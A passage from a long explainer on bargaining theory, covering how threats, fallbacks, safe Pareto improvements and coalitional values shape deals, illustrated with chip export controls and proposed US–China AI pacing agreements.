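The bargainers themselves may also cause a breakdown. In Rasmusen's own model, each party chooses how tough to be, and being tougher brings a larger share but makes a breakdown more likely. In his first example, the parties split the total equally when they reach a deal, but the talks fail half the time. The party with more to lose from a breakdown has less reason to be tough. Suppose we change the example so that B also loses an amount equal to everything at stake if the talks fail. B becomes more cautious, A's share rises to two thirds, and the talks fail one time in three. So if hard bargaining can cause a breakdown, a ban that would follow one can change the terms of the deal.

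### How repetition makes costly threats credible

A loses 1 unit a year while the licence in the table is suspended, so A needs a reason to keep it suspended. In a long negotiation, that reason may be to protect A's later share of the deal.

In the 1990s, Lutz-Alexander Busch and Quan Wen studied this with a model in which the parties choose how to treat each other after each rejected offer. Houba and Bolt, who survey such models, define threats as actions negotiators can take outside the negotiating room, such as a strike or a trade war.

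In the chips example, suppose that only A can restrict exports. Two patterns of behaviour can each sustain themselves:

- A keeps exporting after every rejected offer, and the deal is (5, 5).
- A stops exporting after every rejected offer, and the deal is (6, 4). If A ever fails to stop, both sides expect it to keep exporting from then on, and the deal becomes (5, 5).

If each round lasts a month, A loses a twelfth of a unit by stopping exports for one round, but would lose a full unit in every later year if it failed to stop. A would therefore carry out the threat, and B, knowing this, agrees at once. A can get even more, about 6.5, if it stops exporting only when B rejects an offer and keeps trading when it rejects one of B's.

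So repetition can make the threat credible, but it does not determine whether A will make the threat. Both patterns are consistent with rational behaviour, as are many divisions between them. If B expects A to keep exporting, A may be unable to establish the tougher pattern.

The stubborn types in Abreu and Pearce's 2007 model narrow the range because they give a rational government a reason to keep up a costly restriction. If it eases off, it reveals that it is not stubborn, and the other side can hold out with more confidence. Abreu and Pearce add in their 2015 paper that their analysis extends to games in which conditions change over time. That could cover a country building up its own chip industry, although a threat to cut off chips would lose force as the industry grew.

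Both models assume enforceable contracts. This matters because a binding deal ends the exchange of threats, so B gets something lasting for conceding. If A could sign a deal and then threaten to stop exports again, B would gain much less by conceding. The 2007 result also requires each side to think it at least possible that the other is stubborn. A government that has dropped export bans under pressure before may find it hard to convince the other side of this.

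### What it costs to prepare a threat

Parties often have to spend money on a threat before talks begin. A country might stockpile minerals or hire staff to enforce export controls. Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (2002), in *Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict*, asked how the rule for dividing the gains affects this spending.

In one model, two parties dispute a piece of land. Each divides its labour between making guns and producing goods. Guns improve a party's chance of winning a fight, and therefore its fallback, but leave less to share. The parties then divide the land peacefully by a rule they knew in advance.

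Anbarci and colleagues compared the egalitarian and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions with a third rule, equal sacrifice. Under this rule, both parties give up the same amount, measured from the most each could get without pushing the other below its fallback.

When the parties are alike, each gets half the land under all three rules, so the guns gain neither side any land. The parties still make the most guns under the egalitarian solution and the fewest under equal sacrifice. Both are therefore best off under equal sacrifice, where the division depends least on fallbacks.

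The choice between safety standards shows why. Its frontier has a corner at (6, 6), and fallbacks of (3, 3) lead to a deal there under all three rules. Suppose A can pay to lower B's fallback to 1.

| Rule | New deal | Most that A would pay |
|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | (6.5, 4.5) | 0.5 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | (6.27, 5.2) | 0.27 |
| Equal sacrifice | (6.17, 5.5) | 0.17 |

When payoffs are transferable, all three rules give the same division and the same incentive to spend on threats. A norm of equal sacrifice would therefore discourage this spending more in a dispute over security or standards than in one over licence fees. But equal sacrifice needs a common unit for the two sides' losses, just as the egalitarian rule does for their gains.

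The ranking can fail when the parties are very different. In numerical tests of such cases, Anbarci and colleagues found that sometimes no rule was best for both. They left Nash's solution out of the main comparison because it was hard to analyse, but in simulations it behaved most like Kalai–Smorodinsky. *Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource* extends the comparison to parties that can also trade. If the gains from trade are large, equal sacrifice and the egalitarian solution can each lead to no arming, but Nash's solution always leads to some.

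No court makes governments divide gains by a particular rule. Anbarci and colleagues suggest that diplomats' complaints about threats, which may seem self-serving, help keep a norm against them visible. But a government with strong threats would have little reason to accept the norm, and the result for similar parties includes no compensation for such a government.

### Refusing to reward threats

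A party can also try to make threats against it useless. Schelling first suggests acting before the other side makes its threat, since a threat cannot deter something that has already happened. A country that expects a chip ban could buy chips early. It could also share the risk with others or give up the power to concede. Schelling's examples of giving up that power include bank vaults with time locks and numbered traffic tickets that a police officer cannot erase.

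Another defence is a narrow agenda. In Schelling's example, two countries are negotiating tariffs on cheese and cars, and one could threaten a purely punitive change in some other tariff. That threat is harder to use if the other country's negotiators have authority to discuss only cheese and cars. Similarly, a government might send officials who can agree on safety tests but have no instructions on minerals.

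All these defences must be in place before the other side commits. Once A has bound itself to stop exports, B's refusal to give in only leaves both worse off.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on decision theory and AI risk, has proposed a rule for responding to unfair demands: accept them just rarely enough that making them does not pay. Suppose B considers an even split fair, and A demands 6 of the 10 units and will stop exports if B refuses. If B accepts with probability p, A can expect

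6p + 2(1 − p)

At p = 3/4 this equals 5, the same as the even split. So if B accepts slightly less than three quarters of the time, A does better by asking for 5. Unlike refusing every time, this rule still usually lets the two reach a deal if A sincerely believes that 6 is fair.

But B's refusal is no more credible than A's threat was at the start. Once A has committed, B gets 4 by accepting and only about 3 on average by following the rule. B therefore has to bind itself first, in a way that A can see. If A has already committed, or would make the demand whatever B did, the rule does not deter A and leaves B about one unit worse off on average.

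Governments would also struggle to show that they had refused at random. If A has bound itself only to stop exports when there is no deal, B could instead offer a narrower agreement worth 4.9 to A and 3.9 to B. A would prefer 4.9 to 2, but would have done better by never making the threat. Both sides would then have to resist widening the agreement, even though widening it could benefit them both.

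### Telling a threat from ordinary self-interest

A party can only refuse threats that it recognises. The coco value (from "cooperative" and "competitive"), which Adam Kalai and Ehud Kalai proposed for games with transferable payoffs, does not distinguish threats from other actions. Each party first gets half of the largest total they could achieve together. They then work out what would happen if each tried to maximise its own payoff minus the other's. The party that would come out ahead receives half of the difference from the other.

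In the original chips and minerals example, both parties restrict exports in this contest, so A gets 0 and B gets −1. The gap is 1, which makes the coco value (5.5, 4.5), the same as in Nash's threat game.

The pseudonymous writer Diffractor (2022), in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, objects that the coco value rewards people for inventing new ways to do harm. If A discovers an action that costs it nothing and that B would pay $1,000 to avoid, the coco value gives A an extra $500. Diffractor blames the axiom that having more options never makes a party worse off. In a game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. If one car had no steering wheel, a sensible opponent would swerve. Adding a steering wheel gives that driver another option but a weaker position.

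Diffractor suggests asking what each party would do if the talks failed and nobody expected threats to work. The fallback is then an equilibrium, in which each party's action is best for it given the other's. In the chips and minerals example, both would keep trading, so the fallback is (3, 3) and the deal is an even split. By this test, a chip restriction is a threat if the exporter would drop it once it had no hope of a concession, and ordinary self-interest if the exporter would keep it anyway.

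Unfortunately, A gains by passing off a threat as self-interest. Suppose A really did prefer to keep its chips from B for military reasons, so that the equilibrium fallback was to stop exports, leaving A with 4 units and B with 0. If an agreement were still worth 10, A would get 7. An A that would rather trade should get only 5, so it has an incentive to exaggerate its security concerns. B cannot easily check the claim, especially as real export controls often combine security and bargaining motives.

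Readers of Diffractor's post raised the similar problem that a party might change its own preferences before the talks to get a better fallback. They also noted that nobody observes the outcome of a conflict the parties avoided. A game may also have many equilibria, some much better for one side than the other.

Diffractor then proposed the ROSE ("random-order surplus extraction") value. It is easiest to understand when only one party can act and the other can only pay. Suppose B controls a supply of minerals and has three options.

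| B's action | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Sell the minerals elsewhere | 0 | 4 |
| Supply A | 6 | 2 |
| Buy up A's other supplies | −8 | 3 |

Supplying A gives the largest total, 8 units. B could get 4 by selling elsewhere, so under the ROSE value A pays B 2 units to supply it, and each ends up with 4. The third option doesn't change this split, because B would never choose it for its own sake. Under the coco value, B gets 6 without the third option and 9.5 with it.

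When both parties can act, the ROSE value averages the case in which A moves first and the case in which B does. The first party assumes that the second will follow its own interests, and pays the second only as much as necessary. The second then offers to move to the best joint outcome and keeps the extra value this creates. Suppose A has a button that would reduce B's payoff by 5 units whatever B did. B would accept 5 units less, but cooperation would also be worth 5 units less, so A gains nothing from the button.

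That protection does not cover conditional threats, such as a chip ban that A would lift in return for agreement. Diffractor acknowledges that such threats can still benefit the threatener under the ROSE value, but the threatener's gain depends on how much it would get out of the action, not on how much the action would hurt the other side. If A has an action that would benefit it by 10 units and harm B by 100, B gives A about 10 units not to take it.

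The ROSE value can also seem unfair to a party that has already done its work. A baker whose only alternative is to throw away a finished loaf would get almost nothing for it, so the baker needs to agree on a price before baking. A company that builds a data centre before agreeing on terms might face the same problem.

When payoffs are not transferable, there may be several ROSE solutions, and Diffractor has not proved that one always exists. In a simple bargaining problem, a bad fallback has much the same effect on ROSE solutions as it does under the outside option principle. A party's fallback matters only because it limits how much the other side can demand. If B already prefers A's favourite deal to no deal, making B's fallback worse does not change the solution.

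### Limiting the damage when talks fail

Safe Pareto improvements reduce the harm when bargaining fails, without changing who gets what. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), which studies conflict between AI systems, defines them as changes to the parties' bargaining strategies that make everyone better off, whatever their original strategies were.

In the chips and minerals example, both parties commit to restrict exports, so the fallback is (0, −1) and the deal is (5.5, 4.5). Suppose they agree in advance that if the talks fail, they will impose milder restrictions that leave them with (2, 1), but they instruct their negotiators to bargain as if failure still meant (0, −1). The deal is then the same as before if the talks succeed, and each side is 2 units better off if they fail. If the talks fail one time in four, each side gains half a unit on average.

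Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer developed the idea for parties that delegate to representatives, which could be software agents. It assumes that a representative will play the new game just as it would have played the old one. The parties can then improve outcomes without predicting how the representatives will bargain or agreeing on what would be fair.

Human negotiators may not meet that assumption, because they may take more risks if they know that failure has become less harmful. In the example, both sides are worse off than before if the chance of failure rises from 25 per cent to more than about 39 per cent. AI systems might be better at following such an instruction, particularly if each side could verify how the other's system worked.

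A safe Pareto improvement also does not stop threats from benefiting the side that makes them. A still gets 5.5, and B still gets less than it would if neither side could make threats. This may help persuade A to accept the arrangement, since A keeps its bargaining advantage.

CLR does not assume that safe Pareto improvements will be adopted. AI systems, or the people overseeing them, might make early commitments that rule out such improvements, or they might weaken the other side's reasons for agreeing. CLR plans to test whether AI models endorse actions that unwisely close off safe Pareto improvements. It warns that training models to avoid this could backfire, for instance by making them delay commitments that would have supported such an improvement.

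## Theory for many parties: who gains from a threat and who pays for it

Talks on AI standards can involve a dozen governments and several companies. If A's threat makes B accept a worse deal, some of what B gives up may go to parties that made no threat.

Nash's theorem covers two parties, but Vazirani notes that it extends easily to any number. With n parties, the solution is the feasible agreement that maximises the product of their gains. The theorem still assumes that a deal needs everyone's consent, so no smaller group can make one of its own.

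### One party threatens another

With transferable payoffs, A gets its own fallback payoff plus (s − D)/n, where s is the total payoff to be divided, D is the sum of all the fallback payoffs, and n is the number of parties.

Suppose A commits to a threat that would lower B's fallback by h and A's own by c. The sum of the fallbacks drops by h + c, which leaves that much more to share, and A gets 1/n of it. But A also starts from a fallback that is c lower. Its share of the deal changes by

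(h + c)/n − c = h/n − c(n − 1)/n

The threat benefits the party making it only if h is greater than (n − 1)c. The table applies this condition to the chip threat from the two-party example, which would reduce A's payoff by 1 unit and B's by 3.

| Number of parties | Harm to B needed for the threat to pay | Change for A | Change for B | Change for each bystander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | More than 1 | +1 | −1 | None present |
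| 3 | More than 2 | +0.33 | −1.67 | +1.33 |
| 10 | More than 9 | −0.6 | −2.6 | +0.4 |

With three parties, C gains four times as much as A without doing anything. A and C each get a third of the 4 units that the threat frees, but A also gives up 1 unit of its fallback. With ten parties, A would do better not to threaten B. B's loss grows with the number of parties, n, because B gets back only 1/n of what the threat frees.

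These figures assume equal bargaining power. If A has a share p of the total bargaining power, A gains from the threat when ph is greater than (1 − p)c. A party with half the power in a ten-party negotiation therefore gains whenever h is greater than c, as in a two-party negotiation between equals.

A party can also improve its own fallback, for instance by finding a second supplier of chips. Raising its fallback by 1 unit adds (n − 1)/n to its share, while lowering one rival's fallback by 1 unit adds 1/n, even if the threat would not hurt the party making it. Both gains are 0.5 with two parties, but with ten they are 0.9 and 0.1, so a party then has much more reason to work on its own alternatives than to damage one rival's.

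A gains from a threat only if the total harm to all the other parties exceeds (n − 1)c, so side effects on third parties count too. Suppose there are three parties, and C would take over some of A's sales to B if A stopped exporting, which would raise C's fallback by 1. Subtracting C's gain from the harm of 3 to B leaves a total harm of 2, and A gains nothing from the threat.

A threat that would harm every other party by h frees (n − 1)h + c units, and A's share changes by

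(n − 1)(h − c)/n

A gains from the threat whenever the harm to each other party, h, is greater than the cost to A, c, however many parties there are. With ten parties, a harm of 3 to each of the others and a cost of 1 to A, A gains 1.8 units and each of the others loses 0.2.

Few trade embargoes would meet that description, because an exporter loses sales to every customer it cuts off. If each customer is worth 1 unit to A, A would lose 9 by cutting off all nine, and a harm of 3 to each is again too small. An action fits better if the threatener's loss does not grow with the number of targets. For example, a developer that threatened to abandon a pacing agreement and race ahead might alarm all the others at once.

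### When the parties cannot trade one for one

Suppose payoffs are not transferable but the frontier is flat. Every efficient agreement then satisfies

wA·xA + wB·xB + wC·xC + … = constant

where xA is A's payoff and the weights are fixed. If B gives up 1 unit, A can gain wB/wA units. Nash's solution gives each party the same weighted gain, so A's share changes by

(wB/wA)h/n − c(n − 1)/n

A now gains from the threat if (wB/wA)h is greater than (n − 1)c. This condition converts the harm to B into A's units at the rate the agreement allows, wB/wA. With n = 3, h = 3 and c = 1, A gains 1.33 units if the rate is 2. If the rate is a half, the harm counts as only 1.5, and A loses 0.17. The rate might be that low if A wants military assurances that B can give only at great sacrifice.

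If the deal is at a corner of the frontier, as in the earlier choice between safety standards, a small threat may not change it, and then the bystanders gain nothing either.

### More than one possible outcome

The threat game has a unique result for two parties because their choice of threats is strictly competitive. With three parties, A, B and C, the choice is no longer strictly competitive, because A and C can both gain from a threat against B. A and C may disagree about which of them should make the threat.

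Suppose A sells chips to B, and C sells the machines that B needs to make its own. B needs both, so it loses 3 units whether one seller restricts exports or both do. A seller that restricts exports loses 1 unit. Ordinary trade gives each party 3 units, and an agreement among all three is worth 12 in total. Each cell lists the payoffs of A, B and C in that order.

| | C carries on | C restricts |
|---|---|---|
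| A carries on | Fallback (3, 3, 3), deal (4, 4, 4) | Fallback (3, 0, 2), deal (5.33, 2.33, 4.33) |
| A restricts | Fallback (2, 0, 3), deal (4.33, 2.33, 5.33) | Fallback (2, 0, 2), deal (4.67, 2.67, 4.67) |

If C carries on trading, A does better to commit to restrict, which gives it 4.33 rather than 4. If C restricts, A does better to carry on. In two equilibria only one seller makes the threat, and each seller prefers the one in which the other does it. In a third, each seller commits to restrict with probability 1/3. The expected deal is then about (4.44, 3.11, 4.44), with a 44 per cent chance that nobody threatens B.

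The proof of uniqueness for two parties fails here because A has no threat of its own that guarantees its payoff of 5.33, which depends on C's willingness to bear the loss. The value of moving first also changes. In a two-party negotiation A would want to commit to a threat, but here it would rather commit publicly to keep trading and leave C to make the threat.

The problem arises because the two threats overlap. If restricting chips and restricting machines did separate damage, so that B lost 6 when both sellers restricted, each seller would gain a third of a unit by committing, whatever the other did. Both would then commit, and the deal would be (5.67, 0.67, 5.67).

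In *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, Treutlein extends the threat point to many parties by defining it as a set of actions from which no party could improve its final deal by changing only its own action. Treutlein believes that Nash's two-party proof that a threat point exists carries over, but warns that three or more parties may have more than one threat point, as in the example of chips and machines. Nash's axioms for choosing a threat point also cover only two parties, and Treutlein says only that extending them seems plausible.

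### Deals that leave someone out

So far, a deal has required every party's consent. But if two parties can sign a deal without the third, an agreement that improves on everyone's fallback may still fail.

In one of Treutlein's examples, A and B each choose between keeping 3 units, producing 2.5 for each of A and B, and producing 2 for each of the three parties. C can keep 3 units or give A and B half a unit each. Without cooperation, everyone gets 3. Nash's solution is (4.33, 4.33, 5.67), so C gains most even though it can offer the others very little. A and B would do better to leave C out, since they could then get 5 each. The deal (5, 5, 3) is stable, but it gives C no more than it would get without cooperation.

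In a second example, cooperation between two parties harms the third, as a trade bloc can harm outsiders. With no cooperation, the payoffs to A, B and C are (5, 5, 15). A three-way deal could raise them to (6, 6, 17). But if A and B cooperate only with each other, they get 8 each and C gets only 5. If C insists on at least the 15 it gets when A and B act separately, no deal is stable, because A and B could always do better as a pair.

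Treutlein sees this as a strong argument against using the outcome without cooperation as the disagreement point. He suggests that a better fallback is what each party could get if the others formed the coalition that was worst for it, provided they acted for their own benefit and not to punish it. In the example, this fallback is (5, 5, 5). Treutlein offers this as a route to a stable solution, but it doesn't produce one here, because Nash's solution from (5, 5, 5) is (7, 7, 11), and A and B can still get 8 each by leaving.

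Vohra and Ray (2025), in *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games*, keep Nash's product of gains over individual fallbacks but rule out any deal that some coalition would reject because all its members could do better by leaving. A coalition's threat then follows the outside option principle, meaning that it changes the deal only if the coalition would otherwise leave.

Suppose an agreement among three parties, A, B and C, is worth 12 and each has a fallback of 2, so each gets 4. If A and C could leave together and share 7, nothing would change, because the agreement already gives them 8. If they could instead share 9 in any way they liked, A and C would get 4.5 each under the agreement and B would get 3. Lowering B's own fallback from 2 to 1 would then make no difference. If A and C could not leave together, it would reduce B's share by two thirds of a unit.

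Vohra and Ray then ask which coalitions could carry out such a threat. They require a breakaway coalition to divide its gains by the same rule as everyone else. A and C would have to split their 9 equally, so they would leave only if both were getting less than 4.5. A deal can prevent this by giving just one of them 4.5. The payoffs to A, B and C are then either (4.5, 3.75, 3.75) or (3.75, 3.75, 4.5). B loses only a quarter of a unit, and whichever of A and C does not get 4.5 also ends up with less than 4.

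How well a breakaway coalition does may also depend on how the remaining parties respond. If two states leave a pacing agreement, for example, it matters whether the others keep to it or start racing too. Vohra and Ray work out what each coalition can expect, starting with the smallest. They find that sometimes no stable arrangement is efficient, because breakaway groups are too strong.

### Coalitions that can do harm

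Leaving is only one thing a coalition can threaten. It can also act against the outsiders.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, measured a coalition's strength by the total its members could guarantee themselves whatever the outsiders did. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley used such totals to divide the gains among the parties. Under his rule, the Shapley value, each party gets what it adds to the total when it joins, averaged over every order in which the parties could join one at a time.

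These guarantees leave out what a party loses by carrying out a threat, as they did in the chips and minerals example. Kohlberg and Neyman (2021), in *Cooperative strategic games*, give an example in which two parties can produce 6 units together. If the first cooperates, they split the units (1, 5) or (2, 4). If it refuses, both get nothing. Shapley's original method gives (3.5, 2.5). Now suppose the first party would also lose a unit by carrying out its threat to refuse. Each party can still guarantee itself as much as before, so Shapley's answer stays the same.

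John Harsanyi proposed a remedy in 1963. For every way of dividing the parties into two sides, each side chooses a joint threat that maximises its own total payoff minus the other side's. This is Nash's threat game with transferable payoffs, except that each side may contain several parties. In the example, Harsanyi's method gives (3, 3) at first and (2.5, 3.5) once refusing lowers the first party's payoff by one unit.

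Roger Myerson's 1978 paper *Threat Equilibria and Fair Settlements in Cooperative Games* takes a similar approach. Every set of parties selects a joint threat, and a settlement function turns these threats into a final deal. When payoffs are transferable, only one settlement function satisfies Myerson's two axioms, and it is closely related to the Shapley value.

Kohlberg and Neyman consider both procedures complex and offer a simple formula for Harsanyi's value with transferable payoffs. They define a coalition's threat power as the largest difference it can guarantee between its own total payoff and the outsiders' total, with its members acting as one party and sharing what they know. The outsiders' threat power is always the negative of the coalition's, and the threat power of all the parties together is the largest total payoff they can produce.

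A party's value is the average

(1/n) × (δ1 + δ2 + … + δn)

where δk is the average threat power of all the coalitions of k parties that include it. This is the only rule that satisfies five axioms:

- The parties share the whole of the largest total they can produce.
- Parties in identical positions get the same.
- A party that gets nothing and affects nobody has a value of zero.
- If the parties play two unrelated games at once, their values add up.
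- If no coalition has any threat power and the largest total is zero, everyone's value is zero.

Kohlberg and Neyman call the last axiom balanced threats. The value also never gives a party less than it could guarantee itself alone.

### A worked example

Suppose A, B and C can produce 12 units together. A would end up level with B and C combined, so its threat power is 0. B would end up 3 units behind A and C combined, and C would end up 3 units behind A and B combined.

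| Coalition | Threat power |
|---|---|
| A | 0 |
| B | −3 |
| C | −3 |
| A and B | 3 |
| A and C | 3 |
| B and C | 0 |
| A, B and C | 12 |

A's averages for coalitions of one, two and three parties are 0, 3 and 12, so A gets 15/3 = 5. B's averages are −3, 1.5 and 12, so B gets 10.5/3 = 3.5. C is in the same position as B, so the division is (5, 3.5, 3.5). An even split would give everyone 4, so A's stronger position gets it 1 unit more, while B and C each get half a unit less.

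*Cooperative networks and Hodge-Shapley value* (2022) offers another way to read the formula, in which a coalition's worth is half of what remains after subtracting the outsiders' threat power from the total. A alone is worth (12 − 0)/2 = 6, which is what it would get under Nash's threat game if B and C bargained as one party. By the same rule, B alone is worth 4.5, and A and B together are worth 7.5. A adds 6 if it joins first or last and 3 if it joins second, so its Shapley average is again 5.

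The formula also gives a single answer in the example of chips and machines. A's threat power is −1. If it restricted exports, it would have 2 units against 3 for B and C combined, and C would not restrict while allied with B. C's threat power is also −1. B's is −5, because only one of A and C would need to restrict to leave B with 0 against their 5. The value is (4.67, 2.67, 4.67). The two sellers, A and C, no longer disagree over which of them should make the threat, because they act as one party when they face B. They lose the same amount whichever of them restricts, and they can compensate each other.

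A party may have to pay even though it has no part in the dispute. In another of Kohlberg and Neyman's examples, A and B each choose one of two plans. If both choose the first, all three parties get 2 units, and if both choose the second, all three get 1. If A and B choose differently, nobody gets anything. C makes no choice. The formula gives A and B 2.22 each and C 1.56, because C pays both of them not to disrupt a plan they would want to follow anyway. Without C, A and B would get 2 each.

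### Licences and shared control

Kohlberg and Neyman use the value to study an official who can approve projects and might take bribes. Their model also fits a government that issues chip licences and wants concessions in return, provided the government loses nothing by refusing a licence.

Suppose nine companies each want approval for a project worth 1 unit. The formula gives the government 4.5 units, half the total, if it can decide each case separately, but only 2.5 if it must approve or reject all the projects together. It gets more in the first case because it can side with some of the companies and approve only their projects, whereas a blanket refusal hurts its allies as much as its opponents.

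The n-party Nash product would give the government 0.9 units in both cases. It treats the government as one of ten parties that must all consent, so any company could block everyone's licence. That assumption might make sense for a common standard but not for separate licences.

Scarcity helps the government too. If it can approve only one of the nine projects, the total gain is just 1 unit, but the government gets 0.9 of it because the companies compete for the licence. If one project is worth more than the others, the threat to reject it is weaker, because the government would have to approve a less profitable one instead.

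The number of authorities also matters. With many applicants and a single authority that must approve or reject everything, the authority gets about a quarter of the total. Two authorities get about 42 per cent between them if both must approve, but only about 8 per cent if approval from either is enough. Two countries that control different essential stages of chip production would therefore have much more leverage than two countries that could replace each other as suppliers. An importing country would have good reason to look for a second supplier at each stage.

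Information can give a party leverage even if it has no power to act. In another example, one firm's product could earn 4 units, but only if a second firm uses the same technology and the market favours it. Neither firm knows which technology the market will favour, so together they can expect to earn 2, of which the first gets 1.5 and the second 0.5. A third firm that knows the answer raises the total to 4, and the first firm then gets 2 and the others 1 each. If a fourth firm also knows, the two informed firms get only a third of a unit each, while the second firm's share rises and the first's stays at 2. A developer that was the only one to understand a safety problem might have a similar advantage until others worked it out.

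Each of these examples describes a single negotiation. *Learning Strategic Value and Cooperation in Multi-Player Stochastic Games through Side Payments* (2023) extends the value to games in which conditions change over time, with a separate threat power for each state of the game. For example, a coalition that controlled chip supplies might lose power once outsiders opened their own factories.

### When coalition members cannot pay each other

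Kohlberg and Neyman's formula needs transferable payoffs. Without them, theorists disagree about how much a coalition's threat is worth.

Harsanyi's 1963 solution also covers this case. It assigns every coalition, even those that never form, an internal deal that uses only payoffs its members could obtain. Each member must gain equally from belonging to the coalition, after the theorist has weighted their payoffs to make them comparable.

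In 1969 Shapley proposed a simpler method, the transfer value. It also gives each party's payoffs a weight, but then calculates the ordinary Shapley value as if the parties could transfer the weighted payoffs freely. The weights must allow the parties to reach the resulting division without any real transfers. Smaller coalitions don't have to meet this condition, so their strength may depend on transfers that their members could never make.

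An example modeled on one that Alvin Roth published in 1980 shows how much this matters. Three governments, A, B and C, are choosing a joint standard, and any two of them can adopt one. If A and B adopt one together, each gets 6 units. If C adopts one with either A or B, C gets 9 and its partner gets 3. The government left out gets nothing, and no government can pay another. All three can also agree to a lottery over the standards.

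Every pair produces 12 units in total. Shapley's transfer value treats the 9 and the 3 as if C could share them with its partner, so all three pairs look equally strong and each government gets 4. But A and B would both prefer their own standard, which gives them 6 each and which they can adopt without C.

Harsanyi's solution gives C less. A can get no more than 3 from a standard with C, so equal gains within that pair are 3 each, and the pair counts as worth only 6. B and C's pair also counts as worth 6, and A and B's as worth 12. Shapley's average of what each party adds then gives (5, 5, 2). In *Nontransferable Utility Games and Markets*, Hart calculated Harsanyi's solution for Roth's example and a related one by Wayne Shafer, and argued that it avoids the difficulties with Shapley's value.

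Vohra and Ray's rule leaves C with nothing, because A and B would reject any deal that gave both of them less than 6, and the only feasible deal that avoids this is (6, 6, 0).

In Hart and Mas-Colell's (1996) bargaining procedure, one party makes a proposal that needs everyone's consent, and if anyone refuses, there is a small chance that the proposer has to leave for good. In general this leads to a value that Michael Maschler and Guillermo Owen had introduced. When the efficient deals all have the same total, as here, each of three parties gets the average of three amounts: its payoffs from a deal with each of the other two, and whatever would be left for it after those two had made their own deal. For A these are 6, 3 and 0, and for C they are 9, 9 and 0. The division is (3, 3, 6), which gives C the most.

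| Solution | What it assumes about coalitions | Division in the example |
|---|---|---|
| n-party Nash product | Only an agreement among all parties can bind | (4, 4, 4) |
| Vohra and Ray | Any coalition can leave and sign its own binding deal | (6, 6, 0) |
| Harsanyi | Each coalition can bind itself to a joint threat, and its internal deal must be feasible | (5, 5, 2) |
| Shapley's transfer value | Each coalition can bind itself, and counts as if its members could pay each other | (4, 4, 4) |
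| Hart and Mas-Colell | Everyone still in the talks must consent, and a rejected proposer may have to leave | (3, 3, 6) |
| Myerson | Each coalition can bind itself to a joint threat | Unique rule only for transferable payoffs |
| Kohlberg and Neyman | Each coalition acts as one party and shares its information | Needs transferable payoffs |

The axioms do little to settle the choice between Harsanyi's solution and Shapley's transfer value. Hart (1990), in *Advances in Value Theory*, shows that essentially the same six axioms lead to both. The main difference is that Harsanyi's solution applies them to the payoffs of every coalition, while Shapley's applies them only to the final payoffs of all the parties. Hart conjectures that Shapley's may be better suited to games with many players.

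In the example, the choice depends on who can sign first. If A and B can sign a binding deal before C makes an offer, they have no reason to give C anything. But if C can approach them one at a time, A may accept 3 units for fear that B will take the offer first and leave A with nothing. An even split is easier to defend in that case. A promise between A and B to refuse C's offers would protect them both, but only if each trusted the other to keep it.

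Joint threats have a similar weakness. In the example of chips and machines, A and C can pressure B if just one of them restricts exports, and the other could pay it compensation. If they cannot pay each other, each will want the other to be the one that restricts exports. B could then try to split them, for instance by offering A a slightly better deal than it offers C if A promises to keep exporting.

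## Models and proposals for AI agreements that rely on a threat

Most written proposals for a pacing agreement focus on the United States and China. The proposals differ on what each country would get without a deal, and therefore on whether a deal requires a threat.

### Second place and the threat to throttle

The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib expect China to refuse any pacing deal that puts it permanently in second place. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), they conclude that the United States must be ready to threaten "throttling" to get a deal that binds both countries.

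In bargaining terms, they claim that a deal that froze the American lead would give China less than its disagreement payoff. Whether that is true depends on who would win a race. Suppose, using invented numbers, that without a deal the two countries race, and the winner gets 8 units and the loser −4. They could instead agree to an equal ceiling on AI capabilities, worth 4 units to each country, or to a frozen American lead, worth 7 to the United States and 0 to China.

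| Chance that the US wins a race | Fallback (US, China) | Equal ceiling (4, 4) | Frozen lead (7, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 4 | (−1, 5) | China refuses | China refuses |
| 1 in 2 | (2, 2) | Both accept | China refuses |
| 3 in 4 | (5, −1) | US refuses | Both accept |

Noahpinion's *America is still beating China in the AI race* suggests that China would be much more likely to cooperate if the United States were comfortably ahead. The bottom row partly supports this, because China now accepts the frozen lead, but the United States no longer accepts the equal ceiling. A bigger lead therefore changes which deal is possible and may not make a deal more likely.

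Goldstein and Salib had stressed the middle row in 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that matched OpenAI's o1. In *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, they argued that near parity made racing less attractive to both countries. Effective Altruism Forum commenter alesziegler expects neither country to accept a subordinate position, which would leave a continued race or the same ceiling for both.

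At even odds, both countries already prefer the equal ceiling to a race, so the United States doesn't need a threat. A threat matters in the top row, where China expects to win, as it might well do if the United States seemed likely to slow down alone. Throttling Chinese AI, for example by cutting off chips, could bring the odds back to even, and China would then accept the equal ceiling. The threat would be credible as long as carrying it out lowered the US payoff by less than 3 units, because returning to even odds would raise the US fallback from −1 to 2.

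A much stronger threat would make a deal less likely. If throttling gave the United States a three in four chance of winning, it would rather race than accept an equal ceiling. The only deal left would be one that froze the American lead, which Goldstein and Salib expect China to reject.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants to slow AI down without giving up the American lead. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, sets out three steps:

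- Every leading AI company gives outside evaluators access like that of an employee.
- Companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law gets in the way.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as possible, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

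In November, Amodei returned to the third step in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He wants the United States to seek coordination with China on AI safety while "holding the line on export controls". He considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

Controls that stay in place with or without a deal give the United States no leverage over the deal's terms, though they improve its chances in a race. Beijing has long objected to such controls. In 2023 Xi accused Western countries, led by the United States, of "containment, encirclement and suppression". Beijing would probably see a pacing agreement that left the controls in place as a way to lock in the American lead.

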